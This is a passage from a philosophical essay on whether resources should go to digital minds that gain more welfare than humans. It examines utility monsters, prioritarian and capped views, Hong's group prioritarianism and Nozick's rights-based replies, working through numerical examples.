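The human gets about 0.1% however much there is to divide, so a human in a world a thousand times richer would have a thousand times as much.

However, the logarithm is misleading near zero. As x shrinks, ln(x) falls without limit, so under the formula having nothing is infinitely bad and the human always gets something. But a person with too little dies, and the dead have no welfare, good or bad. To allow for this, let 1 unit be what a human needs to survive, and suppose life at that level is worth 0. If there are 500 units to divide, the human's 0.1% is only half a unit, too little to survive on, so the utilitarian gives the human nothing.

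The human also gets nothing when there are 2,000 units, even though 0.1% of them would be enough to live on. That share, two units, would give the human about 0.7 units of welfare (ln 2) but the digital mind 1.0. The human's share has to reach about 2.7 times subsistence before the human would gain more from it than the digital mind would, which requires a total of about 2,720 units.

A digital mind may not have diminishing returns like ours, since it can spend extra money on running faster. Suppose it gains a steady 0.01 units of welfare from each unit of resources, while the human's welfare is still ln(x). The human should then receive the first 100 units, since each unit after that would add less than 0.01 to the human's welfare, and the digital mind should receive the rest. Barta compares this to a king who lets his peasants eat, though never until they are full, and gives the rest to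 nobles who never tire of feasting.

The many-minds case depends on whether the number of minds is fixed. If 1,000 digital minds already exist, each with the same welfare curve as the human, the best division is equal, and the human again gets 1/1,001. But if resources can also create new minds, each needing half as much as a human to survive, the most efficient allocation for each new mind is about 1.36 units, which yields 1 unit of welfare. A human needs about 2.72 units to reach the same level, which is enough to support two digital minds. The human therefore gets nothing, however rich the world becomes. On these assumptions, humans keep a share only if they take fewer resources to sustain than digital minds.

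| How welfare rises with resources | Human's share of 100,000 units | Human's share of 10 million units |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, digital mind 1% more efficient | 0 | 0 |
| Human ln(x), digital mind 1,000 ln(y) | about 100 | about 9,990 |
| Human ln(x), digital mind 0.01y | 100 | 100 |
| Human ln(x), new digital minds at half the subsistence cost | 0 | 0 |

Humans would do better if digital minds could be satisfied, so that beyond some point more resources would not benefit them. Barta imagines giants who rule over miniature humans and get more out of each pound of food, though both giants and humans can get full. The giants have priority at first, but if there is enough food everyone ends up full, and Barta sees nothing monstrous in that. Creating new digital minds would remove this protection too, since each one would start out unsatisfied.

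### Humans and insects

Humans may already be to other animals roughly what a super-beneficiary would be to us. *Humans are utility monsters*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, points out that nobody planning a hydroelectric dam counts the losses to the squirrels in the valley. The post imagines nine billion utility monsters and a million times as many lesser minds, and notes that ants alone may number about 10¹⁵. We would justify putting ourselves first by saying that we are far more intelligent and emotionally complex than an ant, and the post replies that "that's what a real utility monster looks like."

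What people do is weak evidence of what they ought to do. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan called it obvious that the pain of a creature as stupid as a bug hardly matters. The philosopher Michael Huemer asked how the fact that people kill many insects could be evidence that pain isn't bad. Huemer's point is stronger, since we may be treating insects wrongly.

The comparison is more convincing as an argument for consistency. If we defend our priority over ants by saying that our lives contain more welfare, we have to accept the same defence from a digital mind whose life contains more than ours. We could instead say that the interests of small creatures add up and may outweigh our own. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider the hypothesis that each insect has at least a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain. With about 10¹⁹ insects, their combined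 capacity would equal that of at least ten trillion humans, more than a thousand times the number alive. Anyone who accepts this reasoning for insects will find it hard to reject for a large population of digital minds.

The comparison is inexact because having more welfare per head is different from gaining more per unit of resources. A typical ant weighs a few milligrams, less than a ten-millionth of a human's weight. If it has a millionth of our capacity for welfare, it has more capacity per gram than we do. Humans also have diminishing returns, so a crumb might do more good for a hungry ant than for a well-fed person. We may therefore behave like Nozick's monster without the greater gain from resources that was supposed to justify its behavior.

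A defender of humans can also say that our priority was never based on welfare. A commenter on Chappell's blog post *Num Nums* (2021) notes that many people, including Nozick, base human rights on our ability to make long-term plans, deliberate and hold ethical views. This argument avoids the consistency demand, but it gives humans no advantage over digital minds that can do the same things. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that many deontologists and contract theorists would grant at least equal rights to any being that consciously deliberates as well as we do.

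### A monster that starts in agony

Chappell tries to weaken Nozick's example by changing the monster's starting point. Like Parfit, he doubts that we can imagine Nozick's monster, so he wants to test the distinctive objection it raises, that one individual outweighs everyone else, on a being we can imagine.

Chappell first spreads the benefits out over time, so that each sacrifice gives the monster another century of excellent life. He doubts that this is enough, because extra years seem worth less and less. Suppose you could have fifty more good years for certain, or toss a coin for either a hundred good years or instant death. Tossing the coin seems foolish, which suggests that a hundred good years are worth less than twice as much as fifty. He thinks this is because a normal lifespan is long enough to complete the projects that matter most to us, and anything after that is a minor bonus.

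He therefore lowers the monster's starting point as well. Following Parfit, he holds that there is no plausible limit to how bad suffering can get as its amount grows. We can imagine a being who lives for an extremely long time, cannot be killed and suffers terribly at every moment. Chappell calls him the Negative Utility Monster (NUM). Suppose a large stock of resources belongs to nobody, and anything that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare NUM a year of torture. Under utilitarianism, we should give NUM all of the resources, and Chappell thinks this is very plausibly right.

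In a harder version, the resources already belong to people, who may die without them. No future generations will exist either way, so humanity can enjoy its last few years or end early to relieve NUM. Chappell admits that it is much less obvious here that we should sacrifice ourselves. He still thinks a utilitarian can defend the sacrifice without embarrassment, since it seems unfair for NUM to stay in agony just because we happened to have what he needs.

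If NUM's interests can outweigh everyone else's, it is not absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh the rest. Chappell then has to explain why Nozick's monster still seems so objectionable. Perhaps we imagine a creature that becomes only somewhat happier by eating everyone, which a utilitarian would also oppose. Or perhaps we react as prioritarians, since Nozick's monster, unlike NUM, is not badly off to begin with. He concludes that the objection loses much of its force on either explanation.

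### Testing the inference

Chappell's case counts against the idea that one individual can never outweigh everyone else. It does not show that aggregation is sound, because helping NUM does not require adding up anyone's gains and losses. A year of torture is worse than any one person's week of mild suffering, so someone who compares people one at a time and helps whoever has the most at stake would also give NUM the pile. To test aggregation, we would need a case where the adding makes a difference, such as NUM's agony against a mild headache for each of many billions of people.

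The case also gives us no reason to give resources to those who are already happy. Under utilitarianism, unlike prioritarianism, the value of a benefit doesn't depend on how well off the recipient already is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) notes. Raising NUM from −200 to −100 is therefore exactly as good, for a utilitarian, as raising a blissful mind from 900 to 1,000. If we approve of the first but balk at the second, our intuitions fit prioritarianism better.

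A commenter on *Num Nums* suspects that good and bad outcomes affect our judgment differently in other cases too. In one hypothetical game, you toss a coin until it comes up tails and then suffer 2^N seconds of severe pain, where N is the number of heads. The expected amount of pain is infinite, and we might pay almost anything to avoid playing. Yet few people would pay a million dollars to play if the game gave prizes instead of pain.

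We can't conclude from NUM's case that only misery matters, because NUM is both the worst off and the one who would gain most from the resources. Chappell credits Theron Pummer with a case that separates these two features, the "Priority Monster", and the philosopher Philip Swenson describes a similar one in the comments on *Num Nums*. Swenson's monster is more miserable than any of us, and it would take almost all our resources to make him slightly less so. A utilitarian can refuse to give him the resources because they would do more good elsewhere, but someone who gives enough priority to the worst off cannot. If we also want to refuse, we must think that the size of the gain matters as well as how badly off the recipient is to begin with.

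Some people may also want to spread benefits around for its own sake. An anonymous referee gave Chappell an example in which NUM is at −220 and nine other people are at −200. Each of ten units of resources can give NUM 2 units of relief or anyone else 1. Giving NUM all ten brings everyone to −200 and relieves 20 units of suffering. Giving each person one unit leaves NUM at −218 and the others at −199, and relieves only 11. Some people may prefer the equal division, although the first relieves more suffering and does more for the worst-off person. Chappell replies that it is unfair to treat people identically when one needs the help more and would gain more from it.

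Stroppa's *The Monstrous Conclusion* presents a case that is harder for Chappell's explanations to account for, though it was not written as a reply to him. It compares a hundred billion people leading excellent lives with a world that contains only one being. If that being's welfare is high enough, total utilitarianism ranks its world higher. Nobody loses anything, because the hundred billion need never have existed, and there is no inequality in a world of one. Stroppa still finds the ranking deeply counterintuitive. Anyone who agrees cannot attribute the whole reaction to self-interest or to sympathy for the monster's victims.

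Ordinary prioritarianism doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose we count each person's welfare at its square root, so that gains to the well-off count for less. A hundred billion people with 100 units each then count for 10¹² in total, and a single being with more than 10²⁴ units counts for more than all of them combined. Stroppa's solution is to cap how much one life can count. If Stroppa's reaction is right, Chappell is wrong to reduce the intuition against the monster to the standard prioritarian one.

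Chappell could answer that nobody can imagine a life worth 10²⁴ units. Stroppa responds that we don't need to grasp how good the life is to see that no amount of goodness would be enough. This is doubtful, since a judgment about every possible amount includes amounts nobody can imagine. But the utilitarian then has to defend the ranking by theory alone.

Both of Chappell's explanations also undercut the case for giving resources to digital minds, since a ceiling on one individual's welfare threatens premise 2 and priority for the worse off conflicts with premise 3. Chappell may have answered the utility monster objection to utilitarianism, but his argument would give us a strong reason to help a suffering machine and no reason to direct resources to a contented one.

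### What the conclusion does not license

A utilitarian owes nothing to an AI system that has no welfare, however intelligent it is. If we are unsure whether it has welfare, we have to multiply what it would gain if it does by the probability that it does. Suppose a machine would gain 1,000 times as much as a human if it is conscious. If the chance of that is 1 in 2,000, its expected gain is half the human's, and the human should keep the resources. If the chance is 1 in 100, its expected gain is ten times the human's.

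Doubt therefore protects humans only if it is large compared with the machine's possible advantage. Sebo calls the extreme version of this problem "Pascal's bugging". Nematodes, tiny worms with about 300 neurons each, probably feel little or nothing, but there may be enough of them to matter more in expectation than we do. A utilitarian who would give up everything for a machine with an extremely small chance of being conscious must take the worms seriously too. Sebo notes that we could instead ignore astronomically small probabilities, which means changing the standard theory of rational choice.

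Giving resources to machines that turn out to feel nothing could do great harm. If humanity gave up everything for them, all the welfare in human lives would be lost and none gained. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that treating a being without feelings as if it had them often does less harm than the reverse error. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that this holds in general, because the comparison depends on how often each error occurs and how much harm it does.

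The conclusion also depends on what a digital mind would do with the resources. A system might be capable of living in bliss but spend any extra money on computing digits of pi, which it does not enjoy. On a hedonistic theory, giving it money would not benefit it, and a utilitarian should pay for its pleasures directly or help someone else. On a desire-fulfilment theory, the money might benefit it if it wants the digits and this desire counts towards its welfare.

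Even if digital minds would gain the most from resources, that would not entitle anyone to confiscate property for them. Chappell (2023), in *The abusability objection*, discusses the danger that people will do horrific harm by mistakenly appealing to the greater good, and how best to guard against it. That danger would be high here, because whoever controlled the digital minds would profit from exaggerating the minds' enjoyment.

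### Reasons to keep humans provided for

Shulman and Bostrom derive the utilitarian result by assuming that everyone complies. Real people who expected to lose everything would resist, and the conflict could destroy much of the welfare the transfer was meant to create. Providing for humans might also require very few resources. In the logarithmic example with 100,000 units of resources, giving the human 100 units reduces the digital mind's welfare by about 1 unit out of 11,500. A utilitarian who is even slightly unsure about the theory, or about the machines, could accept that small loss as a precaution against being wrong. Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise that leaves humans a very small share of a much larger total.

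Sebo adds that we know far more about how to improve human lives than insect lives. He also thinks that respecting rights maintains the norms and institutions that promote welfare in the long run, so a utilitarian should usually not make high-stakes decisions by calculation alone. Another reason to look after humans is that what happens to humanity now will probably determine how many minds exist later and how good their lives are.

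These reasons depend on circumstances, and Sebo expects some of them to weaken as our knowledge improves. He imagines future utilitarians building solar-powered networks of happy artificial minds across space. At first, these utilitarians might also create biological minds, if only to reduce the risk of extinction and oversee the expansion. If machines became better at those tasks, this reason for keeping humans would disappear.

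## Keeping welfare as the only value but counting it differently

Someone can reject the utilitarian's conclusion and still hold that only welfare matters. They can deny premise 3, that resources should go where they produce the most welfare, by arguing that some units of welfare count for more than others or that welfare should be added up by group.

### Priority and caps

Utilitarians accept that a rich person gets less welfare from an extra dollar than a poor person does. Prioritarians add a separate claim, that welfare itself counts for less when it goes to someone who already has a lot of it. In *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, Otsuka quotes Parfit's phrase for this, that utility has "diminishing marginal moral importance".

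Prioritarians apply a function to each individual's lifetime welfare and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the function as strictly increasing, so that more welfare is always better, and strictly concave, so that each additional unit of welfare adds less to the total than the one before. If the function is the square root, for example, raising someone from 0 to 100 adds 10 to the total, while raising someone from 900 to 1,000 adds only about 1.6.

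Suppose a human and a digital mind have 100 units of resources to divide. Each unit would give the human 1 unit of welfare or the digital mind 1,000. A utilitarian gives everything to the digital mind. If we add up the square roots of their welfare instead, the best division gives the human about 0.1 units of resources and the digital mind 99.9. A function that flattens faster would give the human more.

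A cap on how much one life can count has a much larger effect in this example. Suppose the cap is 100 units of welfare, the amount in the best possible human life. The digital mind reaches the cap with 0.1 units of resources, so the other 99.9 should go to the human.

Under a strict cap, however, torturing a digital mind for a day would count for nothing if its lifetime welfare stayed above the cap. We could avoid this problem with a curve that levels off gradually, such as 100w/(w + 100), which approaches 100 as welfare w rises but never reaches it. The torture would then count, though very little if the digital mind were extremely well off.

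### Ten digital minds for one human

In *Group prioritarianism*, the philosopher Frank Hong (2024) argues that neither priority nor a cap would save humanity. He assumes that the resources keeping one happy human alive could instead support ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare. He then considers a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, under which replacing a happy human in any population with ten of these minds makes the population better.

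A population that starts with a hundred humans has, after a hundred replacements, a thousand digital minds and no humans. If each replacement is an improvement, the last population is better than all the earlier ones. This conclusion relies on transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The principle compares populations and does not specify how one replaces the other, so the replacement need not involve killing anyone. Humans could die of old age while digital minds take the resources that would have supported another human generation.

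The table shows how several views rank the populations. The figures are the writer's own arithmetic, with a happy human's welfare set at 1.

| How we count welfare | 100 humans | After 1 replacement | After 100 replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 1,099 | 100,000 |
| Average | 1 | about 10 | 100 |
| Prioritarian (sum of square roots) | 100 | 199 | 10,000 |
| Total, with each life capped at 1 | 100 | 109 | 1,000 |
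| Critical-level, with the level at 0.5 | 50 | 1,044.5 | 99,500 |

The prioritarian sum rises because the function is increasing. The function reduces each digital mind's advantage from a factor of 100 to 10, but each of the ten minds still counts for more than the human they replaced. A function that flattens faster would not change this, provided a happy life has positive value. With the cap, each digital mind counts as much as the human, so the ten together still count for more.

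Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from the welfare of each life, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above that level. They would reject the replacement in this example only if the level were higher than 111. But then each happy human and each digital mind would make the world worse, and an empty world would be best. Hong makes the same point without giving a number.

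The average rises only because each digital mind is happier than the human. If the ten minds were only as happy as the human, replacing the human would leave the average unchanged, while the total, prioritarian and capped sums would still rise. So someone who cares about average welfare has no reason to prefer a larger population of equally happy digital minds.

Hong also considers the "variable value" view, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka defended in 1982. On this view, extra people add a lot of value to a small population, but in a large one average welfare matters more. Hurka introduced it with a remark by Thomas Aquinas, that an angel may be better than a stone without two angels being better than an angel and a stone. If we treat humans and digital minds as one population, the view is worse for us than the total view, even though the remark sounds promising for humans, who would be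 the stones. Adding one human to a thousand of Hong's digital minds lowers the average from 100 to about 99.9, and a large population gains almost nothing from the extra person. The view therefore implies that we should not allow the human to exist, even if supporting them took no resources.

In an earlier draft, posted on LessWrong under the initials FSH, Hong adds sufficientarianism to the views that give no reason to keep humans. Sufficientarians care most about whether everyone has enough, and the digital minds would have enough. Strong person-affecting views block the argument, but on Hong's account they make the two populations incomparable and so do not imply that replacing humanity would be worse.

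Priority and caps can therefore restrain one very efficient mind, because they limit how much each life adds, but they don't limit the number of lives. This remains a problem even if the digital minds already exist and no more are created. If value is the sum of the logarithms of everyone's welfare, and welfare rises in proportion to resources, each individual should get an equal share. With a thousand digital minds for each human, humans would together get about 0.1% of the resources.

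### Counting welfare by group

Hong proposes applying the concave function to groups instead of individuals. We first add up the welfare of all humans and, separately, the welfare of all digital minds. We then apply the function to each group's total and add the two results. He calls this group prioritarianism.

Hong takes it as given that sacrificing all of humanity would be wrong and looks for a theory that agrees, while holding that only welfare has value and that we should judge acts only by their consequences. He does not claim that this is the best argument for keeping humans. People who believe in rights, or in values other than welfare, already have reasons to oppose replacement. Hong wants those who care only about welfare to have one too, partly because humanity could be in danger if experts on population ethics concluded that replacing us was obligatory.

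Three examples support the idea that the welfare of groups matters:

- Two equally qualified and equally well-off people apply for a job. One belongs to a historically privileged group and the other to a marginalised one. Many people think it would do more good to hire the second.
- We can create a reserve in which 100 polar bears each get 5 units of welfare a year, or destroy the bears' habitat and build a mall that gives 1,000 humans 1 extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, but many people would save the bears.
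- Two groups are equally well off today, but one used to oppress the other. Many people think it would be better to transfer some welfare to the group that suffered, even if the total stayed the same.

Hong acknowledges that we could explain these reactions by valuing diversity, biodiversity and justice in their own right, but he prefers a single explanation based on fairness between groups. However, the job and reparations cases both involve past wrongs, and digital minds would not have wronged humanity merely by being happier. Someone who wants to compensate the victims of injustice need not think that a group deserves extra weight just because its total welfare is low. The polar bear case involves no injustice, but our reaction to it may depend on the loss of a species or the much larger benefit to each bear.

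Group prioritarianism also fits poorly with the idea that only welfare matters. Suppose a human has 10 units of welfare and a digital mind has 20, and they exchange levels. The same two amounts of welfare exist before and after, but the value of the outcome usually changes because the groups' totals have changed. A group prioritarian therefore needs to know who belongs to which group, which a utilitarian or an ordinary prioritarian does not.

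### How much humans would get

Let x be the share of resources that goes to humans and y the share that goes to digital minds, so that x + y = 1. Hong's formula for the value of the outcome is

value = g(welfare of the digital group) + g(welfare of the human group)

where g is an increasing, concave function. In his example, digital minds turn resources into welfare 1,000 times as efficiently as humans, because the same resources support ten times as many individuals with 100 times the welfare. If humans get x units of welfare from their share, the digital minds get 1,000y from theirs.

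With the square root as g, we want to make √(1,000y) + √x as large as possible. At the best division, a little more would do equal good on either side:

√1,000/(2√y) = 1/(2√x), so y = 1,000x

Humans get 1/1,001 of the resources, or about 0.1%. Hong notes that if digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get about 0.01%, the same share as in Shulman and Bostrom's proposed compromise. This match depends on choosing both the square root and an efficiency of 10,000, so it is not evidence for either figure.

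If g is the natural logarithm, the value is ln(1,000y) + ln(x), which equals ln(1,000) + ln(y) + ln(x). The efficiency of digital minds now adds only a constant, which does not affect the best division. Humans and digital minds should each get half, however efficient the digital minds are.

We can treat both functions as members of one family. The rest of this calculation is the writer's own arithmetic. Suppose the value of an extra unit of welfare to a group with total welfare w is

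g′(w) = w^(−e)

A higher e means that the value of extra welfare falls faster as the group becomes better off. Setting e to 0 gives total utilitarianism, 0.5 gives the square root (multiplied by 2, which doesn't affect how outcomes rank), and 1 gives the logarithm. Economists often use this family of functions to model priority for the worse off, as *Eigenism* (2026) notes.

An extra unit of resources adds 1,000 × (1,000y)^(−e) to the value if it goes to digital minds and x^(−e) if it goes to humans. Setting the two equal gives the best ratio of digital to human resources:

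y/x = 1,000^((1 − e)/e)

| e | Humans' share of resources | Digital welfare for each unit of human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | 9.1% | 10,000 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 50% | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 90.9% | 100 |
| 2 | 96.9% | about 32 |
| 3 | 99.0% | 10 |

The efficiency of digital minds affects their share in two opposite ways. They gain more welfare from each unit of resources, but they are also better off as a group, so each extra unit of welfare matters less. The first effect is stronger when e is below 1 and the second when e is above 1, so at e = 2, making digital minds more efficient would reduce their share.

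As e increases from 0.5 to 1.5, the human share rises from a thousandth to more than nine tenths. Because e describes how much we ought to care about one group's gains compared with another's, no experiment on minds or computers could measure it. We therefore cannot use group prioritarianism to decide how to divide resources until we have made a further moral judgment about e, which largely determines the answer.

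Nebel and Stefánsson, in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, identify a problem with trying to find e by asking what we think about small, familiar inequalities. They find that, for a broad family of prioritarian theories, a reasonable dislike of small inequalities leads to an unreasonable dislike of large ones, even when half the population would gain an arbitrarily large amount.

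Suppose two groups have equal welfare and e is 2. If one group loses 1% of its welfare, the other has to gain about 1.02% to make up for it, which seems moderate. But if one group loses half its welfare, no gain to the other could make up for it, not even becoming a billion times better off. Someone could find the first judgment sensible and the second absurd, even though both follow from the same curve.

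### When the last human is worth keeping

With the square root, Hong's view protects humanity only weakly. If we set the welfare humanity could get from all the resources at 1, the best division has a value of √1,001, or about 31.64, while giving everything to digital minds has a value of √1,000, or about 31.62. Replacing humanity completely would therefore reduce the value of the world by only 0.05%, and a small practical disadvantage of keeping humans could outweigh that.

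The protection also depends on the size of the world. With enough resources for eight billion humans, 0.1% would support about eight million people. But in Hong's example, where all the resources support only a hundred humans, it would support a tenth of a person. One human and 990 digital minds have a value of √1 + √99,000, or about 315.6, while a thousand digital minds have a value of about 316.2, so replacing the last human still makes things better. By this arithmetic, the square-root version favours keeping the last human only if the resources could support at least 251 humans.

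Hong describes a hundred humans as an underestimate, so the small example does not refute his view. It does show that Beneficent Replacement can be false as a general rule even when most individual replacements are improvements. If group prioritarians use a square root function, they should welcome nearly all the replacements and object only to the last few.

With the logarithm, losing humanity would be infinitely bad if it reduced the human group's total to zero, so we should always keep some humans. This protection is much stronger, but it depends on how the logarithm behaves near zero, which is hard to defend. The logarithm would also make losing any other group infinitely bad, however small. And if we count the welfare humans have already had, the human total cannot fall to zero.

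### What counts as a group

All these results assume exactly two groups. The digital minds could replace us if every individual were a separate group, since group prioritarianism would then become ordinary prioritarianism. They could also replace us if everyone belonged to one group, since the view would then generally rank populations by total welfare.

Hong suggests that a group matters morally if belonging to it helps explain very large differences in welfare. We would not give special weight to people whose surnames begin with K, but we might to a race or gender whose members are much worse off because of how society treats them. By this test, humans and super-beneficiaries are different groups. Hong does not require groups to pass this test. He would still treat humans as a separate group if digital minds were only as happy as we are, and he thinks a human minority might then deserve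 human schools and planets suitable for humans, much as a linguistic minority may deserve schools in its own language.

A critic could define a group as everyone with exactly the same welfare as Bob. Membership in this group trivially explains its members' welfare, so the group passes the test. If nobody else has exactly Bob's level, Bob is a group of one, and grouping everyone this way brings us back to ordinary prioritarianism. Hong answers that this is an objection to a theory of groups, not to group prioritarianism itself. We do not think that giving something to Bob's group makes the world better just because it is Bob's group, so we should reject that way of dividing people.

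Hong defends this method by comparing it with the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. On Lewis's account, "if the president had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been an explosion" is true if an explosion occurs in the possible worlds most similar to ours where he pressed it. We are confident that the button would have worked, even though a world in which it malfunctions might seem more similar to ours overall than one with a nuclear explosion. We therefore conclude that overall similarity of that kind is the wrong kind to use. Hong thinks we should use our judgments about how to share resources in the same way, to work out which groups matter.

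The method may be a reasonable way to make our judgments consistent, but it cannot persuade someone who doubts that humans deserve a separate share. If we count humanity as a group because we think humans should keep something, it is circular to use that grouping as evidence for the same conclusion.

The number of digital groups is also uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could come in many varieties, some of which differ more from each other than a human mind does from a cat's. Suppose there are 99 digital groups, each 1,000 times as efficient as humans. The human share then falls from 50% to 1% with the logarithm, from 97% to about 24% at e = 2, and to about 0.001% with the square root.

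Animals raise the same difficulty. Hong's polar bear example treats one species as a group. If ten thousand animal species with welfare all counted as groups, humanity's share with the logarithm would be less than one part in ten thousand, even without any digital minds. Humans could get a larger share by counting each nation as a group, but other animals and digital minds could be subdivided too. A defender of group prioritarianism needs a reason to separate humans from machines without dividing minds any further.

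### Whether a new group improves the world

Dividing a population into more groups can raise the value of the outcome without helping anyone. For any concave g that is zero at zero, g(a) + g(b) is at least g(a + b). If g is the square root, a single group with 1,000 units of welfare counts for √1,000, or about 31.6. Two groups with 500 units each together count for about 44.7.

Hong uses this to construct an absurd case in which a society starts to oppress its bald members and thereby turns them into a separate group. If the oppression reduces the bald people's total welfare from 500 to 400, the square-root sum is about 42.4, still much higher than before, so on this way of counting the oppression has improved the world.

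To rule this out, Hong adopts the Strong Group-Affecting Principle. Under this principle, if two populations contain different groups, neither is better, and they are not equally good either. We can improve the world by making a group happier, but not by creating a happy group. Hong models the principle on Narveson's slogan about people.

Hong admits that the principle also has an awkward consequence. If creating a group by oppression cannot make the world better, it cannot make it worse either. A weaker principle would treat the effect on groups as only one of several considerations, so we could condemn the oppression for lowering total welfare. But total welfare could then also outweigh the harm to humanity as a group, and the case for replacing us would return. Hong chooses the strong principle partly to protect humanity, so it gives little independent support to the conclusion that we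 should not be replaced.

We might expect the principle to make a world of digital minds incomparable with a world that also contains humans. Hong avoids this by pointing out that humans already exist. He distinguishes three possible histories:

1. Only humans ever exist.
2. Humans and digital minds live together.
3. Humans die out, and digital minds replace them.

The human group exists at some time in all three histories. Histories 2 and 3 contain the same two groups, so we can compare them, and Hong concludes that history 3 is worse. He likens the difference to that between Alice living alongside Bob and Alice being killed to create Bob. Once digital minds exist, the principle therefore gives us a reason to preserve humanity, whereas a strong person-affecting view would not.

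However, history 1 is incomparable with both of the others. If humanity could only remain alone or be completely replaced, then on Hong's view, replacement would not be worse. The view would also give us no reason for or against creating digital minds.

A revised form of the replacement argument takes advantage of this. Suppose each human is replaced by ten digital minds that belong to a new group. None of these replacements makes the world better or worse. Hong replies that we could not really do this, because a new set of minds would not become a separate group until we treated it completely differently socially. But developers might be able to design minds with very different abilities and levels of welfare, and by Hong's own test such differences can separate groups.

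### Counting the past

Parfit objected that people who want the highest average welfare might need to study ancient Egypt before having children. If the ancient Egyptians were extremely happy, a new child with an ordinary happy life would lower the average across history, so having the child would be wrong. This seems ridiculous, since the Egyptians' happiness has nothing to do with whether the child should exist.

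Group prioritarianism also makes history relevant. Suppose Asim, an Egyptian, and Brandon, who is not Egyptian, are equally well off today, and we have one chocolate bar to give. If Egyptians have had more total welfare over the centuries than everyone else, then on this view we should give it to Brandon. Hong finds this less troubling than Parfit's case because neither gift makes the world worse, and nothing follows about whether a group should continue to exist. He also considers it an advantage to take history into account, because group prioritarians can still count what an oppressed group lost after its descendants have become as well off as everyone else, when ordinary prioritarians may see no reason to pay reparations.

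But counting past welfare could reduce humanity's share. Hong's 0.1% figure leaves out the welfare humans have already had, while digital minds start with none. Suppose all the remaining resources could give humans a thousand times as much welfare as they have had in their entire history. With the square root, humans would already have had their full share, so digital minds should get everything that remains. With the logarithm, humans should still get almost half. These figures are also the writer's own, but the conflict is in Hong's theory, because counting past welfare supports reparations for an oppressed group but also reduces what is owed to a group with a long and fairly happy past.

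### Royals and masses

Giving priority to a group can mean neglecting the individuals who need help most. If digital minds are very well off as a group, a small benefit to a comfortable human may count for more than a large benefit to a digital mind in misery. Hong accepts that a better-off member of a disadvantaged group will sometimes get priority over someone worse off. He thinks that otherwise, huge numbers of digital minds with slightly less welfare than the average human could crowd out human needs. Ordinary prioritarians do face this danger, because they would have to help those minds first.

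In the earlier draft, FSH suggests giving priority to the worse off within each group as well. A miserable digital mind would then take priority over a happy one, but a comfortable human could still take priority over both.

Hong considers a harder case, which he calls "Neglect the masses". A few royals are extremely well off, and an enormous number of poor people have lives barely worth living. We can use a rare resource either to double every poor person's welfare or to create one more royal, whose life would be just okay. If there are enough poor people, their total welfare is higher than the royals', so the royals are the disadvantaged group. Hong says that if g is concave enough, we should create the extra royal.

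The condition on g is important. Suppose ten royals have 1,000 units of welfare each, or 10,000 in total, and a trillion poor people have 0.01 units each, or 10 billion in total. The new royal would have 10 units.

| g | Gain from doubling the welfare of the poor | Gain from one more royal |
|---|---|---|
| Square root (e = 0.5) | about 41,000 | about 0.05 |
| Logarithm (e = 1) | about 0.69 | about 0.001 |
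| −1/w (e = 2) | 0.00000000005 | about 0.0000001 |

With the square root or the logarithm, we should help the poor. Only the last function favours the royal, by a factor of about 2,000. When e is above 1, the value of doubling a group's welfare shrinks towards zero as the group grows, so a large enough population of poor people always loses to the royal. This is also the range in which humans get more than half of the resources in competition with digital minds, so only someone who wants humans to get more than half has to face the royals objection.

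Hong's first reply is to use Hurka's variable value view to calculate each group's welfare before applying g. Extra people with barely tolerable lives would then add little to the masses' total, and the royals would no longer look disadvantaged merely because there are few of them. Hong concedes that the variable value view has problems, as does every view that avoids Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

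In his second reply, Hong accepts that we should sometimes favour the few. If we always favoured the masses, we might have to give all our resources to insects, or to a swarm of AI systems with even less welfare than insects. If we always favoured those with the best lives, we would have to give everything to super-beneficiaries. Hong sees group prioritarianism as a reasonable middle ground, and he is willing to accept some implausible verdicts for the sake of human survival.

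The reply is weaker as a defence of fairness. A group's total welfare can be low because its members are badly off or because it has few members. In a world with many digital minds, humans could receive priority just because there are few of them, even if every human was already living well.

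## Denying that greater gains create a stronger claim

Hong wanted a reply for people who care only about welfare. Anyone who thinks other things matter too can answer the utilitarian more directly, by denying that a digital mind has a stronger claim to my electricity just because it would gain more from it. Philosophers have defended this denial in several ways, some of which work well against a single blissful mind but badly against a large population.

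### Rights and property

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* opens with the claim that individuals have rights, and that there are things no person or group may do to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that people have these rights before any government or contract exists, so the rights also limit what governments may do. Nozick treats these rights as side constraints in his objection to utilitarianism.

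This reply works whether there is one digital mind or many. A mind that would get a thousand times as much from my electricity as I do still may not take it. Essential Scholars points out that if one person is not justified in violating your rights, neither is a large group that he belongs to or leads. A billion digital minds therefore have no more right to my electricity than one does.

Nozick left open whether these limits are absolute or may be violated to avoid a moral catastrophe. A digital mind in endless agony might be such a catastrophe, but a happy mind's failure to become happier is much harder to see as one.

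Nozick's entitlement theory, set out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, also bases property rights on history instead of welfare. Under this theory, people are entitled to what they justly acquired, what others justly transferred to them, and what they receive to put right a past injustice. In his best-known example, basketball fans willingly pay a little extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up much richer than they are. Nozick saw nothing unjust in the result. A rule that resources should go to whoever gains most would require someone to keep interfering with such choices.

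But the entitlement theory protects whoever owns property, human or not. If humans freely spend their savings on the services of digital minds, the digital minds become entitled to the money. Humans who live on wages could do even worse. Shulman and Bostrom describe how employers might keep producing digital workers until wages fell to the cost of running one more, which may be too little for a human to live on. Since nobody had stolen anything, a human with no property would have no right to support under Nozick's theory.

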